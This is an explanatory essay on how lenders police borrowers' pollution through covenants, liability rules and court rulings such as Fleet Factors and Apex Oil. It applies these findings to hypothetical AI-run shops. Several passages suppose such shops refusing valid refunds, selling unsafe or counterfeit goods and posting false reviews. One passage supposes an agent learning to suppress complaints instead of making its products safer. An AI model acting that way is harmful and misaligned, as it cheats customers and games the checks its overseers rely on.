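Pollution is the best-measured harm that borrowers do to people outside the loan. Since 1987, many American plants have had to report their annual releases of nearly 600 chemicals. Public companies also publish their important loan agreements, so researchers can compare what a lender asked a polluter to promise with what the polluter did afterward. The plants supply their own figures, so a reported fall in pollution may be larger than the real one.

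### What polluters promise their lenders

Lenders use four kinds of environmental covenant:

- A compliance covenant requires the borrower to obey environmental law.
- An information covenant, also called a disclosure covenant, requires it to report environmental problems or let the lender inspect its sites and records.
- An action covenant requires it to prevent damage or clean it up.
- An audit covenant requires it to hire professionals to carry out an environmental audit.

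Dai, Macciocchi and Morris, in *Environmental Covenants and Lenders' Economic Incentives*, found a compliance covenant in every contract they studied, so its presence is little evidence of a particular lender's concerns. Choy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Public Environmental Enforcement and Private Lender Monitoring*, found at least one other kind of environmental covenant in 42 percent of loans. About half of those loans required only disclosure, and the rest required the borrower to take action, commission an audit or both.

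Even an action covenant may depend on how much the borrower could owe. Dai, Macciocchi and Morris reproduce one that requires the borrower to clean up pollution on and off its property, but only once the lender reasonably believes that a problem could create "a liability exceeding a Material Environmental Amount". A leak that made the neighbors ill but was unlikely to cost the company much would not trigger the duty.

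These covenants don't seem to have spread as public concern about pollution grew. Lui (2021), in *Essays on Accounting and Environmental Covenants in US Private Lending Agreements*, reports that over time fewer contracts included them and lenders required compliance with fewer environmental laws. Lui counted specific clauses about environmental law, whereas Dai, Macciocchi and Morris also counted general promises to obey all laws. That probably explains why Lui found a decline and they found compliance covenants everywhere.

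### Pollution that damages the lender's claim

Dai, Macciocchi and Morris argue that how much a lender cares about pollution depends on whether and when the polluter will have to pay for it. If the polluter never pays, the lender may not care. If it pays promptly, the cost appears in its accounts and ordinary loan terms are enough. Environmental covenants are most useful when a large bill arrives years later, which they describe as the historical pattern in the United States. Their examples include a $5.15 billion bill in 2014 involving the bankrupt chemical company Tronox.

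A government claim for cleanup costs can also rank ahead of a secured loan. Suppose a company has assets of 130 and owes 100 to a secured lender, and its waste does 60 of damage. If the victims have ordinary unsecured claims, the lender still receives 100 and the victims share 30. If the government instead has a cleanup claim of 60 that ranks first, the lender receives only 70. The lender has a financial reason to prevent the damage only in the second case.

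Where pollution ends up also matters to lenders. A lender that takes over a factory after a default takes on its contaminated soil, but not the smoke it has already released. According to Dai, Macciocchi and Morris, land and water pollution on the borrower's site affects what a lender can claim in bankruptcy, while air pollution and pollution elsewhere do not. They therefore predict that only on-site land and water pollution will lead lenders to use environmental covenants. If they are right, a lender might worry less about a factory that burned a toxic by-product than about one that stored it in a pond, even if the fumes harmed more people.

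They tested the prediction using data from 2002 to 2022, separating emissions by type and location, which earlier studies of these covenants had not done. They conclude that lenders monitor borrowers in response to regulators making polluters bear the costs. Morris (2025) called the research a working paper in an August 2025 talk announcement, so the details may change. Published results from Choy, Jiang and colleagues are consistent with this conclusion. Loans secured by land or buildings were more likely to have environmental covenants where public enforcement was more intense.

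### When government enforcement brings lenders in

Choy, Jiang and colleagues found that heavy polluters were more likely to have environmental covenants where regulatory enforcement was more intense. They measured enforcement by the average number of inspections and enforcement actions per manufacturing plant in each state and year. Among borrowers with these covenants, those facing stricter enforcement cut their toxic releases more after taking out the loan. The pattern was stronger for companies at greater risk of bankruptcy, which suggests that lenders were worried about being repaid. *Lenders' Environmental Monitoring* (Lee and Zakota, 2024) likewise links the covenants to lenders' need for monitoring, especially where financial distress and regulatory enforcement are real risks.

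In states with strict enforcement, borrowers reduced emissions more if their contracts required an audit or action as well as disclosure. Choy, Jiang and colleagues found no evidence that financial covenants had the same effect. A lender's power to cut a company's spending, which earlier studies document well, is therefore not enough to reduce its emissions.

States with strict inspectors may differ from other states in ways that also affect pollution. To get around this problem, Cen, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the Green Line*, use narrow victories by Democratic candidates in congressional elections, a method they credit to Choy, Jiang and colleagues. Chance largely decides a very close election, so a change in enforcement that follows one is less likely to reflect the state's existing industries or attitudes.

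*When Climate Regulations Step In, Do Lenders Step Back?* (Demerjian, Park and Yang, 2025) seems to contradict these results. According to a summary by Dai, Macciocchi and Morris, the study found that regulation replaced monitoring by lenders in states that adopted targets for greenhouse gas emissions. Dai and his co-authors attribute the difference to timing, since Choy, Jiang and colleagues studied enforcement after the fact, while Demerjian, Park and Yang studied rules that apply in advance.

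An example shows how both results could be true. Suppose a factory has a 10 percent chance of a serious leak, inspectors discover one leak in five, and a discovered leak would cost the lender $200,000. The lender's expected loss is $4,000, so it would not spend $5,000 on monitoring even if monitoring were certain to prevent the leak. If inspectors start discovering two leaks in five, the expected loss rises to $8,000 and monitoring becomes worthwhile. If a new rule then requires a safer tank and cuts the chance of a leak to 2 percent, the expected loss falls to $1,600 and the lender can stop monitoring.

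Lenders may also have reacted differently because greenhouse gases don't contaminate land held as collateral. The two studies don't show which explanation matters more.

In *Debt structure and environmental compliance*, Van Tassel models a polluting company that can borrow to pay for cleaner equipment. The company may invest too little because part of the benefit goes to its existing lenders. In the model, oversight through the loan contract adds to public enforcement only once enforcement reaches a minimum level, which rises with the amount of pollution. Loan contracts would therefore help least where a serious harm has no effective regulator.

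Business customers seem to behave differently from lenders. Cen and colleagues examined 6,031 supply contracts from 1996 to 2022, of which about 21 percent contained environmental covenants. Suppliers that accepted these covenants cut emissions by about 5 percent of the sample average, and the effect was stronger where public enforcement was weak. The customers may have wanted to protect their own reputations or satisfy shareholders who wanted cleaner suppliers. A large company that buys from an AI-run supplier might therefore insist on better conduct when the supplier's bank would not.

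### One penalty can affect many borrowers

When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) penalizes one company, other companies that share its lender also seem to pollute less. Dai, Landsman and Peng (2024), in *Spillover Effects of Environmental Enforcement Actions through Private Lending*, studied 33,924 yearly observations of public companies between 1987 and 2020. They identified enforcement actions that cost a borrower at least $100,000 in penalties, compliance or cleanup. They then followed companies that the EPA hadn't targeted but that had a loan arranged by the same bank. In simplified form, they estimated:

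log(toxic releases) = b × (lender exposed × after the action) + company effects + industry-year effects

The company effects control for lasting differences between companies, and the industry-year effects control for changes that affect a whole industry. The estimate of b was −0.291, which means that companies with an exposed lender released about 25 percent less than if they had followed the trend at comparable companies (e^−0.291 is about 0.75).

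The reduction was larger when the lender had more at stake. The estimates imply a fall of about 33 percent when enforcement costs were large relative to the lender's loans to the penalized companies, and 12 percent when they were small. The fall was about 39 percent among companies that had borrowed from the same lender before, and 18 percent among the rest. Chava and Roberts had found the opposite pattern for investment, which long-standing borrowers cut less after a financial breach. A company that has relied on one bank for years may have more to fear from losing it, even if the bank is normally lenient.

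Borrowers responded to their lenders' concern by changing production processes and daily practices such as maintenance, and their net profit margins fell by about 0.3 percentage points. They didn't close plants or reduce production significantly. Exposed lenders were more likely to stop lending to companies whose releases had risen, while other lenders showed no such pattern.

Companies in the same industry or state as the penalized plant might have cut pollution simply because they expected an inspection. Dai, Landsman and Peng repeated the analysis without plants that shared its industry or state, and the effect remained. However, they didn't observe what lenders said to borrowers. Large banks are also more likely to have a penalized borrower, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the clients of large and smaller banks. The two groups followed similar trends before the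 penalties, which makes this less of a concern.

People near these plants may well have benefited, but the lenders' motives seem close to those skeptics describe. The lenders reacted after the government had shown that pollution could cost a borrower money, and the effect was larger when the cost was larger. Dai, Landsman and Peng combined all on-site releases, so their result doesn't show whether companies cut the air pollution that a lender has least reason to fear.

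### What follows a breach

Lui used company filings from 1996 to 2016 to study borrowers that had broken environmental covenants. Their lenders didn't charge them more or tighten their financial covenants afterward, and the borrowers' later contracts contained fewer environmental requirements. Companies that had broken environmental law but had no such covenant faced more of these requirements in their next contract. Lenders may add these terms when a violation surprises them and relax them once they understand the problem.

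Borrowers increased their capital spending within four and eight quarters of breaching an environmental covenant, whereas capital spending usually falls after a financial breach. Lui found no rise at companies that broke environmental law without a covenant, and concludes that the contract influenced the borrowers' investment. Some of the money probably paid for cleaner equipment, but capital spending also includes ordinary machines and buildings, so the figures don't establish that the companies became cleaner.

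Lui's results are some of the most useful for judging AI-run businesses, because the breach concerns conduct rather than finances. They suggest that a lender can get a borrower to change without punishing it, perhaps by agreeing on a plan to fix the problem. They also suggest a business that expects to repay has little reason to fear higher interest for breaking a promise about its conduct.

### Lenders with reasons of their own

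A lender may care about a borrower's conduct even when its loan is safe, because protests against the borrower can threaten the lender's own business. Citizens Bank agreed in 2016 to help finance the Dakota Access Pipeline, an oil pipeline from North Dakota to Illinois. Protesters went to the bank's branches, and some depositors withdrew their money. The bank left the loan in March 2018, according to Dai, Landsman and Peng.

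Public criticism also helped produce the Equator Principles, voluntary standards that leading international banks introduced in 2003 for managing environmental and social risks. The banks designed them for project finance, but some later applied similar checks to ordinary corporate loans. By January 2023, 138 financial institutions in 38 countries had adopted them.

*The Economic Consequences of Firms' Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, examines loans from Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and J.P. Morgan, which adopted the principles at different times between 2003 and 2006. It compares them with loans from banks that adopted the principles later or never did. After adoption, the four banks used more covenants covering information, action and audits. Loans with environmental covenants were also more likely to be renegotiated or terminated early, so the covenants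 seem to have had some practical effect. The borrowers' environmental performance improved.

This is the best evidence that a lender's public commitment can change a borrower's conduct, though cleaner companies may have sought out these banks. Amiram and colleagues tested for this by examining companies that had borrowed from the same bank before and after adoption, and their results held.

Borrowers from the four banks also paid lower interest. Amiram and colleagues attribute this partly to lower environmental risk, so the banks may have become better at protecting repayment rather than more concerned about outsiders. The result also may not extend to every later pledge. *Carbon Emissions and the Bank Lending Channel* (2024) describes the effect of more recent climate commitments on lending and company behavior as "largely unresolved".

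Sustainability-linked loans tie the cost of borrowing to the borrower's conduct. In 2020, JetBlue and its lenders agreed that the airline's interest rate and fees would depend on a published score for its environmental, social and governance performance. Such loans can cover harm unrelated to collateral. For example, Dell has promised more sustainable packaging, and the clothing company Lululemon has promised to close its gender pay gap.

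The price adjustments are usually very small. Cuttino, in *Private Debt for Public Good*, reviewed more than 125 of these agreements with American public companies. Missing a target never threatened cancellation of the loan and typically changed its cost by only 0.05 to 0.10 percentage points. That is $250,000 to $500,000 a year on a fully drawn $500 million loan, but it would be only $25 to $50 a year on a $50,000 loan to an AI-run shop, which might save $1,000 in a month by refusing valid refunds. Nguyen and Uzonwanne (2024) note that skeptics call such terms window dressing, and with adjustments this small the criticism seems fair. A much larger adjustment could work, but a borrower would have little reason to accept it while other lenders offered ordinary loans.

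CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026) attributes this kind of switching to differences in how lenders judge climate risk and in the rules countries impose on them. Erten and Ongena's *Do Banks Price Environmental Risk?* also suggests that lenders differ, finding that weakly capitalized ones in particular charge more to borrowers with a large environmental footprint. A bank that drops a polluter may therefore protect itself and its reputation without reducing pollution, if another bank or lender lends to the polluter instead.

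### Which harms by an AI-run business a lender would notice

For an AI-run business, harm that spoils something the lender could seize is the closest equivalent of on-site pollution, while harm that falls entirely on other people is more like air pollution. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Conduct | Who bears the harm | What the lender could lose | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying heaters with no safety certificate | Buyers and their neighbors | Stock it can't lawfully resell | On-site pollution |
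| Selling counterfeit bags | Customers and the brand's owner | Stock, and perhaps the shop's marketplace account | On-site pollution |
| Collecting personal data unlawfully | The people in the database | A customer list it can't sell | On-site pollution, if the list is collateral |
| Posting false reviews of a rival | The rival and its customers | Usually nothing | Air pollution |
| Throwing returned batteries in the trash | Waste workers and neighbors | Usually nothing | Air pollution |

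Harm that does not threaten repayment can come to threaten it. For example, if a marketplace began closing the accounts of shops that post false reviews, a lender relying on a shop's future sales would have a reason to check for false reviews. The marketplace would then affect the lender much as stricter inspectors do in the pollution studies.

The four kinds of environmental covenant would also be easy to adapt. The shop could promise to obey consumer law, forward every warning from a regulator or marketplace to the lender, and recall dangerous products. An audit covenant could require it to pay testers to pose as customers and report how the agent treats them. If lenders behaved as they do with polluters, they would ask for information more often than for audits or corrective action.

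Lenders to autonomous AI businesses would have much less outside help in checking what a borrower tells them. Lenders to manufacturers can use public inspections and reported violations, but no agency keeps a yearly inventory of the false reviews or unfair refusals at each online shop. An agent's own records could fill part of this gap if the lender had a reason to read them.

Most of this evidence comes from public companies with factories, and many AI-run businesses will have little property to contaminate. Their lenders would depend more on future sales, so they might pay more attention to mistreated customers and less to harm to strangers. Unlike some environmental cleanup claims, the claims of cheated customers and injured strangers rarely rank ahead of a secured loan, so the studies of polluters probably overstate how closely a lender would watch an AI-run shop for harm to outsiders.

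## What happens when the law makes lenders pay for harm

Lenders monitored polluters most closely where public enforcement put their own money at risk, which suggests that lawmakers can influence what lenders look for. The third view of lender oversight builds on this, holding that if lenders lost money when their borrowers harmed outsiders, they would have a reason to use their inspections, covenants and control over cash to prevent that harm.

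Cuttino defends a version of this view, arguing that policy should shift the cost of harm to outsiders onto borrowers, lenders or both, and then make use of the lenders' monitoring. Many scholars conclude instead that such harm is a poor subject for private oversight. Cuttino also proposes mandatory disclosure and a certification scheme for "sustainability agents", the banks that help choose the targets in sustainability-linked loans.

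### The worked example under different rules

In the earlier example, a firm owes 100 to a secured lender. If the firm is careful, it ends up with 130. If it is reckless, it usually ends up with 150, but there is a 10 percent chance of an accident that leaves it with 100 and causes 500 in harm to outsiders. After repaying the lender, the owner expects 45 from recklessness and 30 from care.

Now suppose the law ranks the victims first. After an accident they take the whole 100 and the lender gets nothing, so the lender expects to lose 10 if the firm is reckless. A lender that knows about the plan in advance will ask for a larger repayment, F, and breaks even when:

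0.9 × F = 100, so F = 111.1

The owner keeps 38.9 if the plan succeeds, or 35 on average. That is still more than 30, so the owner accepts the higher charge and goes ahead.

Suppose instead that the lender must also pay the 400 of harm that the firm's assets don't cover. Its expected loss rises to 50, and it breaks even when:

0.9 × F − 0.1 × 400 = 100, so F = 155.6

The firm has only 150 even when everything goes well, so nobody will fund the reckless plan.

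The owner gains an extra 15 from recklessness, so it can afford to compensate a lender that expects to lose 10 but not one that expects to lose 50. The lender therefore doesn't have to bear all of the harm. If the victims are paid first and the lender adds 60 of its own money, the lender expects to lose 16, and the owner does slightly better by being careful.

| Rule | Lender's expected loss if the firm is reckless | Break-even repayment | Owner's expected payoff from recklessness (care pays 30) | What victims receive after an accident |
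|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender ranks first | 0 | 100 | 45 | 0 |
| Victims rank first | 10 | 111.1 | 35 | 100 |
| Victims rank first and lender adds 60 | 16 | 117.8 | 29 | 160 |
| Lender pays all unpaid harm | 50 | 155.6 | No loan available | 500 |

Full liability can also make a lender spend too much on prevention. Suppose the lender has already lent on the terms for a careful firm, and then suspects that the owner will switch to the reckless plan. It would spend up to 50 on monitoring to stop the switch. Society loses only 35 from recklessness, because the owner's gain of 15 offsets part of the harm, and the lender has no reason to count that gain. If monitoring costs 40, the lender will pay for it and leave society 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. (Anyone who thinks an owner's profit shouldn't count against strangers' injuries will worry less about this.)

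A lender that expected to lose only 16 would not make that mistake, but it would also refuse to spend 20 on monitoring that was well worth having.

### When liability makes accidents more likely

These figures assume that the lender knows which plan the owner will follow. *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford, 1995) showed that lender liability can make accidents more frequent when the lender doesn't know this. *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (Bellon, 2021) explains that this result assumes that a loan contract can't fully specify the borrower's safety practices, that an accident bankrupts the firm, and that lenders compete with one another.

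Suppose a shop borrows 80. It ends the year with 150 if it has no accident and with nothing if it has one. The owner can cut the chance of an accident from 20 to 10 percent by doing extra safety work, at a personal cost of 5. A lender who has no liability and expects the owner to do this work asks for a repayment of 88.9. The owner would then keep 61.1 in a year without an accident. Cutting the chance of losing that amount by 10 percentage points is worth 6.1, so the owner does the work.

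If the lender had to pay 150 after every accident, it would need to ask for 105.6 even if it expected the owner to be careful. That would leave the owner with 44.4. The safety work would then be worth only 4.4 to the owner, who would stop doing it. The lender foresees this and asks for 137.5. The shop still gets its loan, but the chance of an accident doubles.

The higher repayment weakens the owner's motive to prevent accidents because the owner pays it only if there is no accident. After an accident, the owner has nothing left, whatever the repayment was. Pitchford therefore favors partial lender liability, or an equivalent rule that requires owners to invest a minimum amount of their own money. The capital tests in the Delaware draft resemble such a rule.

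Other economists reached more favorable results by changing the assumptions. Bellon cites Heyes (1996) and Balkenborg (2001) for the case where the lender has strong bargaining power. Such a lender normally earns more than it needs to break even, so it can afford to reward the owner for avoiding accidents.

Suppose the shop would end a good year with 250 and has only one possible lender. With no liability, the lender would ask for almost all of the 250. The owner would have little to lose and would skip the safety work, and the lender would receive about 200 on average. If the lender asked for just under 200, the owner would do the work, but the lender would receive only about 180 on average. If each accident also costs the lender 300, the average falls to about 140 when the owner skips the work and about 150 when the owner does it. The lender now earns more by asking for less, because the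 owner then does the safety work.

In a reply, Pitchford (2001) accepted that creditors' bargaining power and wealth reduce the perverse effect. A small AI-run shop with few places to borrow might fit the case Heyes and Balkenborg describe. Pitchford's warning would be more relevant if many lenders competed for the shop's business.

Lewis and Sappington (2001), in another comment on Pitchford's paper, considered firms that can have a small accident and survive it. As Bellon explains, a lender can then penalize small accidents and reward a clean record. This can produce the ideal level of care if the borrower can't hide small accidents and if the precautions that prevent them also prevent large ones.

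An AI-run shop with good records might meet the first of these conditions, since a mislabeled product or a late recall would be hard to hide. The second is more doubtful, because an agent whose credit shrinks after every recorded complaint could learn to prevent complaints without making its products safer.

In the model in *Environmental Risks*, lender liability also makes a bank more willing to refinance a firm after an accident, and a firm that expects this help has less reason to invest in prevention. Theory alone therefore can't establish whether making lenders pay would reduce harm.

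### How American law changed its mind about lenders

A disagreement between American courts let researchers test these theories. The Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980 (CERCLA, or "Superfund") lets the EPA recover the cost of cleaning up a contaminated site from its owners and operators, among others. They can be liable even if they followed every regulation, and someone who contributed only a little pollution may have to pay for the whole cleanup. The average cleanup cost about $25 million to $30 million in 1995. The act exempted secured lenders that did not participate in "management", but it didn't define the term well.

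In *United States v. Mirabile* (1985), a federal court in Pennsylvania held that a lender could give a borrower financial advice without becoming liable, as long as it stayed out of day-to-day production. *United States v. Fleet Factors* (1990) concerned a lender to a Georgia cloth-printing company whose plant was contaminated with toxic chemicals and asbestos. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, was much stricter. It held that a lender could be liable if its role in the borrower's finances showed a "capacity to influence" the treatment of hazardous waste, even if it had never used that capacity.

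Almost any lender with covenants and a right to inspect has some capacity to influence its borrower. Mondaq's *Managing Lender Liability* describes past fears that lending on contaminated land would collapse. *Environmental liability and the capital structure of firms* reports a wider concern that companies would borrow much less from banks if banks were liable for pollution.

In 1992 the EPA issued a rule to protect lenders, but a court nullified it two years later, according to FindLaw's *Federal and State Superfund Statutes Are Amended to Protect Lenders*. Congress then rejected the Fleet Factors test in the Lender Liability Act of September 1996. Under that act, a lender becomes liable if it takes over decisions about environmental compliance or runs the site much as a manager would, but not if it merely has the power to do so.

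The act also created a safe harbor, a list of things a lender may do without becoming liable. A lender may include environmental covenants in the loan, inspect the site, require the borrower to deal with a leak, and renegotiate or enforce the agreement. According to the law firm Chapman and Cutler, a lender that forecloses must try to sell the property at the "earliest practicable, commercially reasonable time". Secured lenders still have an exemption, according to EPA guidance (2023).

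### Pollution after the 1996 act

The 1996 act removed a serious risk for lenders in the Eleventh Circuit but changed much less elsewhere. Bellon used this difference to test the competing theories:

effect of the act = change in the Eleventh Circuit − change elsewhere

Pollution in the Eleventh Circuit should have risen relative to other places after 1996 if fear of liability had led lenders to restrain polluters, or fallen if Pitchford's effect had been stronger.

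Firms whose lenders faced less liability polluted more. In the latest version of the paper, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), these firms also cut their investment in pollution abatement technology by 14.7 percent. Their production and employment changed only slightly.

The 2021 draft used data on 3,400 plants between 1992 and 1999, including 250 in the Eleventh Circuit. Bellon found that on-site pollution covered by CERCLA rose by about 13 percent at the Eleventh Circuit plants compared with plants elsewhere. Air pollution, which doesn't create the same liability, hardly changed. If the plants had just been producing more, air pollution should have risen too. The increase was larger at firms with heavy debts, at firms closer to bankruptcy, and for chemicals that cause cancer, all cases in which a lender would have had most to fear from the old rule.

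The 2021 draft reported a 36.64 percent fall in abatement, more than twice the 2026 figure. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, since the earlier one covers only changes to production processes. The draft also reported more violations of hazardous waste rules, but that result reverses when the analysis leaves out controls for trends over time, so it deserves little weight.

The explanation also changed. In 2021, Bellon had no good data on the firms' loans and attributed the effect mainly to monitoring. The 2026 version emphasizes price. Lenders facing more liability charged higher interest rates, which gave firms a financial reason to become cleaner. These lenders may also have monitored borrowers by making shorter loans, which borrowers have to renew more often.

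Loan pricing helps explain why the results differ from Pitchford's prediction. In Pitchford's model, a liable lender charges more regardless of the borrower's precautions, which leaves the owner with less to protect. But if a lender charges dirty firms more than clean ones, a firm can save money by cleaning up. A lender to AI-run shops might similarly charge less to those that pass regular safety tests.

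However, a higher interest rate doesn't always change behavior. In *Priced Only When It Hurts*, Ongena, Qui and colleagues (2026) found that American banks charged polluters more after becoming subject to government stress tests, especially if the banks were short of capital. The increase was similar to the effect of a one- or two-notch credit downgrade, but emissions did not fall. A borrower may see little point in cleaning up if its rate depends on its bank's condition.

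Oppla's *Working Paper on the climate-biodiversity-pollution nexus* describes a 2025 study of 832 euro-area banks, which found that they adjusted interest rates and the size of loans relative to collateral in line with EU laws on pollution and biodiversity. This is further evidence that lenders respond to the law, but Oppla's summary includes no evidence that borrowers polluted less.

The main weakness of Bellon's research is that only one circuit had the strict rule, so something else that happened in its three states after 1996 could have raised pollution there. Bellon compared 12 measures of state taxes, economic growth and public finances and found no difference that could explain the result. The case for lender liability would still be weaker if it rested on this episode alone.

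### The Apex Oil ruling

A 2008 court decision provides a test of the opposite change, because it made creditors bear more of the cost of pollution. A company reorganizing under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code can shed many old debts, and courts had often treated cleanup duties as such debts. This left more money for creditors but could leave taxpayers to pay for the cleanup.

Apex Oil filed for bankruptcy in 1987 and later reorganized. In 2004 the government sued to make it clean up an old site under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act (RCRA), which governs hazardous waste. Apex Oil argued that the cleanup duty was a debt its bankruptcy had canceled, because it would have to pay other firms about $150 million to do the work. On July 28, 2008, a federal district court in Illinois disagreed, reasoning that RCRA allowed the government to demand a cleanup but not to accept money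 instead. The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

Chen and colleagues studied 563 public companies from 2004 to 2012. They expected the ruling to matter mainly for companies that produced a lot of RCRA waste and were also relatively likely to go bankrupt. They therefore compared heavy polluters with lighter ones, and did so separately for companies with high and low default risk. Among the riskier companies, the ruling had these effects on heavy polluters compared with lighter ones:

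- Their overall interest rate rose by 27.7 percent. For a company paying 3.1 percent, that would mean a new rate of about 4 percent.
- The margin they paid above a benchmark rate on bank loans rose by 25.43 percent.
- Their plants carried out 68 percent more pollution prevention activities.
- Their plants' releases of RCRA chemicals, excluding air pollution, fell by 37.5 percent.

Chen and colleagues found no significant change in any of these measures at companies with low default risk. Employment and sales did not fall at the heavily polluting plants, so the plants don't seem to have cut pollution by producing less. The ruling also affected companies outside the Seventh Circuit, probably because it gave the government a legal strategy it could use elsewhere.

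The ruling came only weeks before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, so the crisis could explain why weak companies paid more to borrow. But it doesn't readily explain why they released less of the chemicals covered by RCRA and no less of other highly toxic chemicals. That difference is also evidence against the theory that companies were preparing for stricter regulation under President Obama.

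It is less certain how much of the improvement came from creditor pressure. Chen and colleagues observed interest rates and pollution but not the conversations between lenders and borrowers. Some companies may have cleaned up on their own initiative to obtain cheaper credit, or because they could no longer expect bankruptcy to remove the cleanup duty.

Starks points out in *Review of Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* that the ruling matters only when a bankrupt company keeps operating. A small AI-run shop that fails will probably close, and a duty that survives reorganization would then do little for its victims.

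The Apex Oil ruling put creditors in roughly the same position as the lender in the worked example when the victims rank first. These creditors could lose what they had lent but no more, whereas a lender liable under CERCLA could owe far more than the loan. Ranking the victims first didn't change the owner's choice in the example, but real companies did change their behavior after the ruling, probably because they gained less from polluting than their creditors stood to lose.

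### The danger of taking control

Lenders have a reason to intervene when they must pay for harm their borrowers cause. But much of the ordinary law on lender liability discourages intervention by making lenders liable for it. Burcat, Shorey and colleagues (1991), lawyers writing soon after the Fleet Factors decision, recommended approaching environmental cases from the perspective of this older law.

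In *A. Gay Jenson Farms v. Cargill* (1981), the Minnesota Supreme Court considered a lender that had become deeply involved in its borrower's business. Cargill, a large grain trader, financed a local company called Warren Grain & Seed and bought most of its grain. Cargill audited Warren, criticized its finances and regularly recommended changes. Warren also needed Cargill's consent to pay dividends or take out a mortgage. At one point Cargill concluded that Warren needed "strong paternal guidance".

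Warren collapsed owing $3.6 million to Cargill and about $2 million to 86 farmers. The court held that Warren had been Cargill's agent, meaning someone who legally acts for another, so Cargill had to pay the farmers. The judges accepted that lenders often have some of these powers, but they considered all of them together, along with Cargill's own interest in obtaining the grain. By this reasoning, an online marketplace that lent to an AI-run shop, earned fees from its sales and told it what to stock could face a greater risk of liability than a bank.

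American bankruptcy courts can also rank a lender's claim behind those of other creditors if the lender behaved unfairly and harmed them, a remedy known as equitable subordination. Ordinary enforcement of a loan agreement usually doesn't lead to this. In the *Clark Pipe* case of 1990, a lender had reduced its advances until the borrower could pay little beyond what it needed to keep selling its inventory. Suppliers went unpaid, but the Fifth Circuit let the lender keep its priority because it had used its contractual rights without running the company. A lender that chose which of a shop's suppliers got paid would have a weaker case for keeping its priority.

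In British law, a shadow director is someone whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director may have to contribute to the company's debts if the company kept trading when it had no reasonable prospect of avoiding insolvency. English courts have been reluctant to treat a bank as a shadow director merely because it set conditions for its support. It is unclear how they would treat a lender whose software regularly gave instructions to a company's AI agent, because the definition refers to directors.

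These rules encourage a lender to protect its own money and otherwise keep its distance. Fleet Factors had a different effect because a lender couldn't easily avoid liability by staying passive. If its ordinary loan terms already gave it the capacity to influence the borrower, it would bear the risk anyway and might as well use its influence. This may be why borrowers in the Eleventh Circuit polluted less under a rule that seemed to penalize influence.

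With an AI-run borrower, the line between monitoring and control would be hard to draw. Reading the agent's records is clearly monitoring, and writing its daily instructions is clearly control. A spending limit, a veto over changes to the AI model, or software that blocks purchases from unsafe suppliers could count as either. Lawyers might advise a lender to avoid these terms, even though some of them would protect outsiders the most.

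### Options for AI-run borrowers

The following rules are ways lawmakers could combine these ideas. All the evidence for these rules comes from businesses run by people.

One option is to pay injured outsiders before secured lenders. A lender could still protect itself by collecting repayment from an AI-run shop before anyone discovered the harm, so the rule might also need to let victims recover recent repayments from the lender.

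Lawmakers could instead make the lender pay for harm that the shop's assets don't cover, up to a cap such as the size of the loan. In the worked example, if victims are also paid first, a cap of 100 would reduce the owner's expected payoff from recklessness to 25, below the 30 from care. A cap would also limit the excessive monitoring that full liability can cause. According to Pitchford, partial liability can provide more money for victims than an equivalent minimum capital rule. However, an owner could weaken the effect of capped liability by borrowing small amounts from many lenders, none of which would have much reason to monitor.

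A third possibility is a safe harbor for specific kinds of monitoring. A lender to an AI-run shop might be free to read the agent's records, send test customers, block large payments, require a recall and pause the agent after a serious incident. It would lose this protection if it chose the shop's suppliers or wrote the agent's everyday instructions.

A safe harbor would remove one obstacle to monitoring but wouldn't give the lender a reason to monitor. The 1996 act protected inspections and environmental covenants, but it also made lenders less likely to pay for pollution, and Bellon found that pollution rose. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by protecting only lenders that carry out a listed set of checks and imposing capped liability on the rest. If the checks cost $500 and skipping them exposed the lender to $1,000 of expected liability, it would carry them out.

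Under a conditional safe harbor, lenders might do only the checks it requires. A lender could run every check, learn nothing useful and owe the victims nothing. The certified specialists Cuttino proposes might do the work more carefully, though they would need some protection from lenders that wanted lenient checks.

Ranking victims first is the simplest of these changes, and the Apex Oil study offers some support for it. But if an AI-run shop rents its computing power, holds no inventory and sends its spare cash to its lender each week, there will be almost nothing for victims to claim, whatever their rank. Capped liability would help them more, as long as they could show which company's agent had caused the harm.

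## Whether loan terms can bind a business run by software

Even a lender with a strong legal reason to prevent harm can act only through the terms of its loan. Lenders developed such terms for companies whose managers work at human speed, seldom all change overnight, and lose something if the company fails. An AI-run business may differ in all these ways.

### Finding out in time

Suppose an AI-run shop must send its lender accounts 45 days after each quarter ends, and its agent starts selling unsafe heaters on January 5. The quarter ends on March 31, so the lender receives the accounts on May 15, 130 days after the first sale. An agent that makes 40 decisions a day will have made 5,200 by then.

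Expensive mistakes can happen much faster than that. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that ran four research agents in late 2025. Two of the agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days, and the team found out when it received a bill for $47,000.

A lender can shorten the delay with a live account feed, in which the bank reports each transaction as it happens. It can also have the bank enforce a spending cap, or make its draw stop automatic. The table compares these tools with quarterly accounts, assuming a cap of $3,000 per payment and a draw stop that depends on the share of orders in dispute.

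| Event at the shop | Quarterly accounts | Live account feed | Spending cap | Draw stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 order for unwanted candles | Show it months later | Shows the payment the same day | Blocks the payment | No effect |
| Agents stuck in an expensive loop | Show it months later | Shows it once the provider charges | May block the payment, but the shop still owes the money | No effect |
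| Refusing valid refunds | Show higher profit | Shows nothing | No effect | Works if enough customers dispute the charge |
| Selling heaters with no safety certificate | Show ordinary sales | Shows ordinary purchases | No effect on orders under $3,000 | Works only after complaints |

Faster payment data would help a lender most in detecting waste. It would show little about deception or danger, because a payment record gives only the amount, the date and the payee. A $2,000 payment for certified heaters looks the same as a $2,000 payment for dangerous ones, and a refund the agent refuses leaves no payment record.

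Cryptocurrency lending already uses something close to a real-time covenant. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) describes programs that lend against collateral worth more than the loan and monitor the borrower's solvency continuously. A common measure is:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

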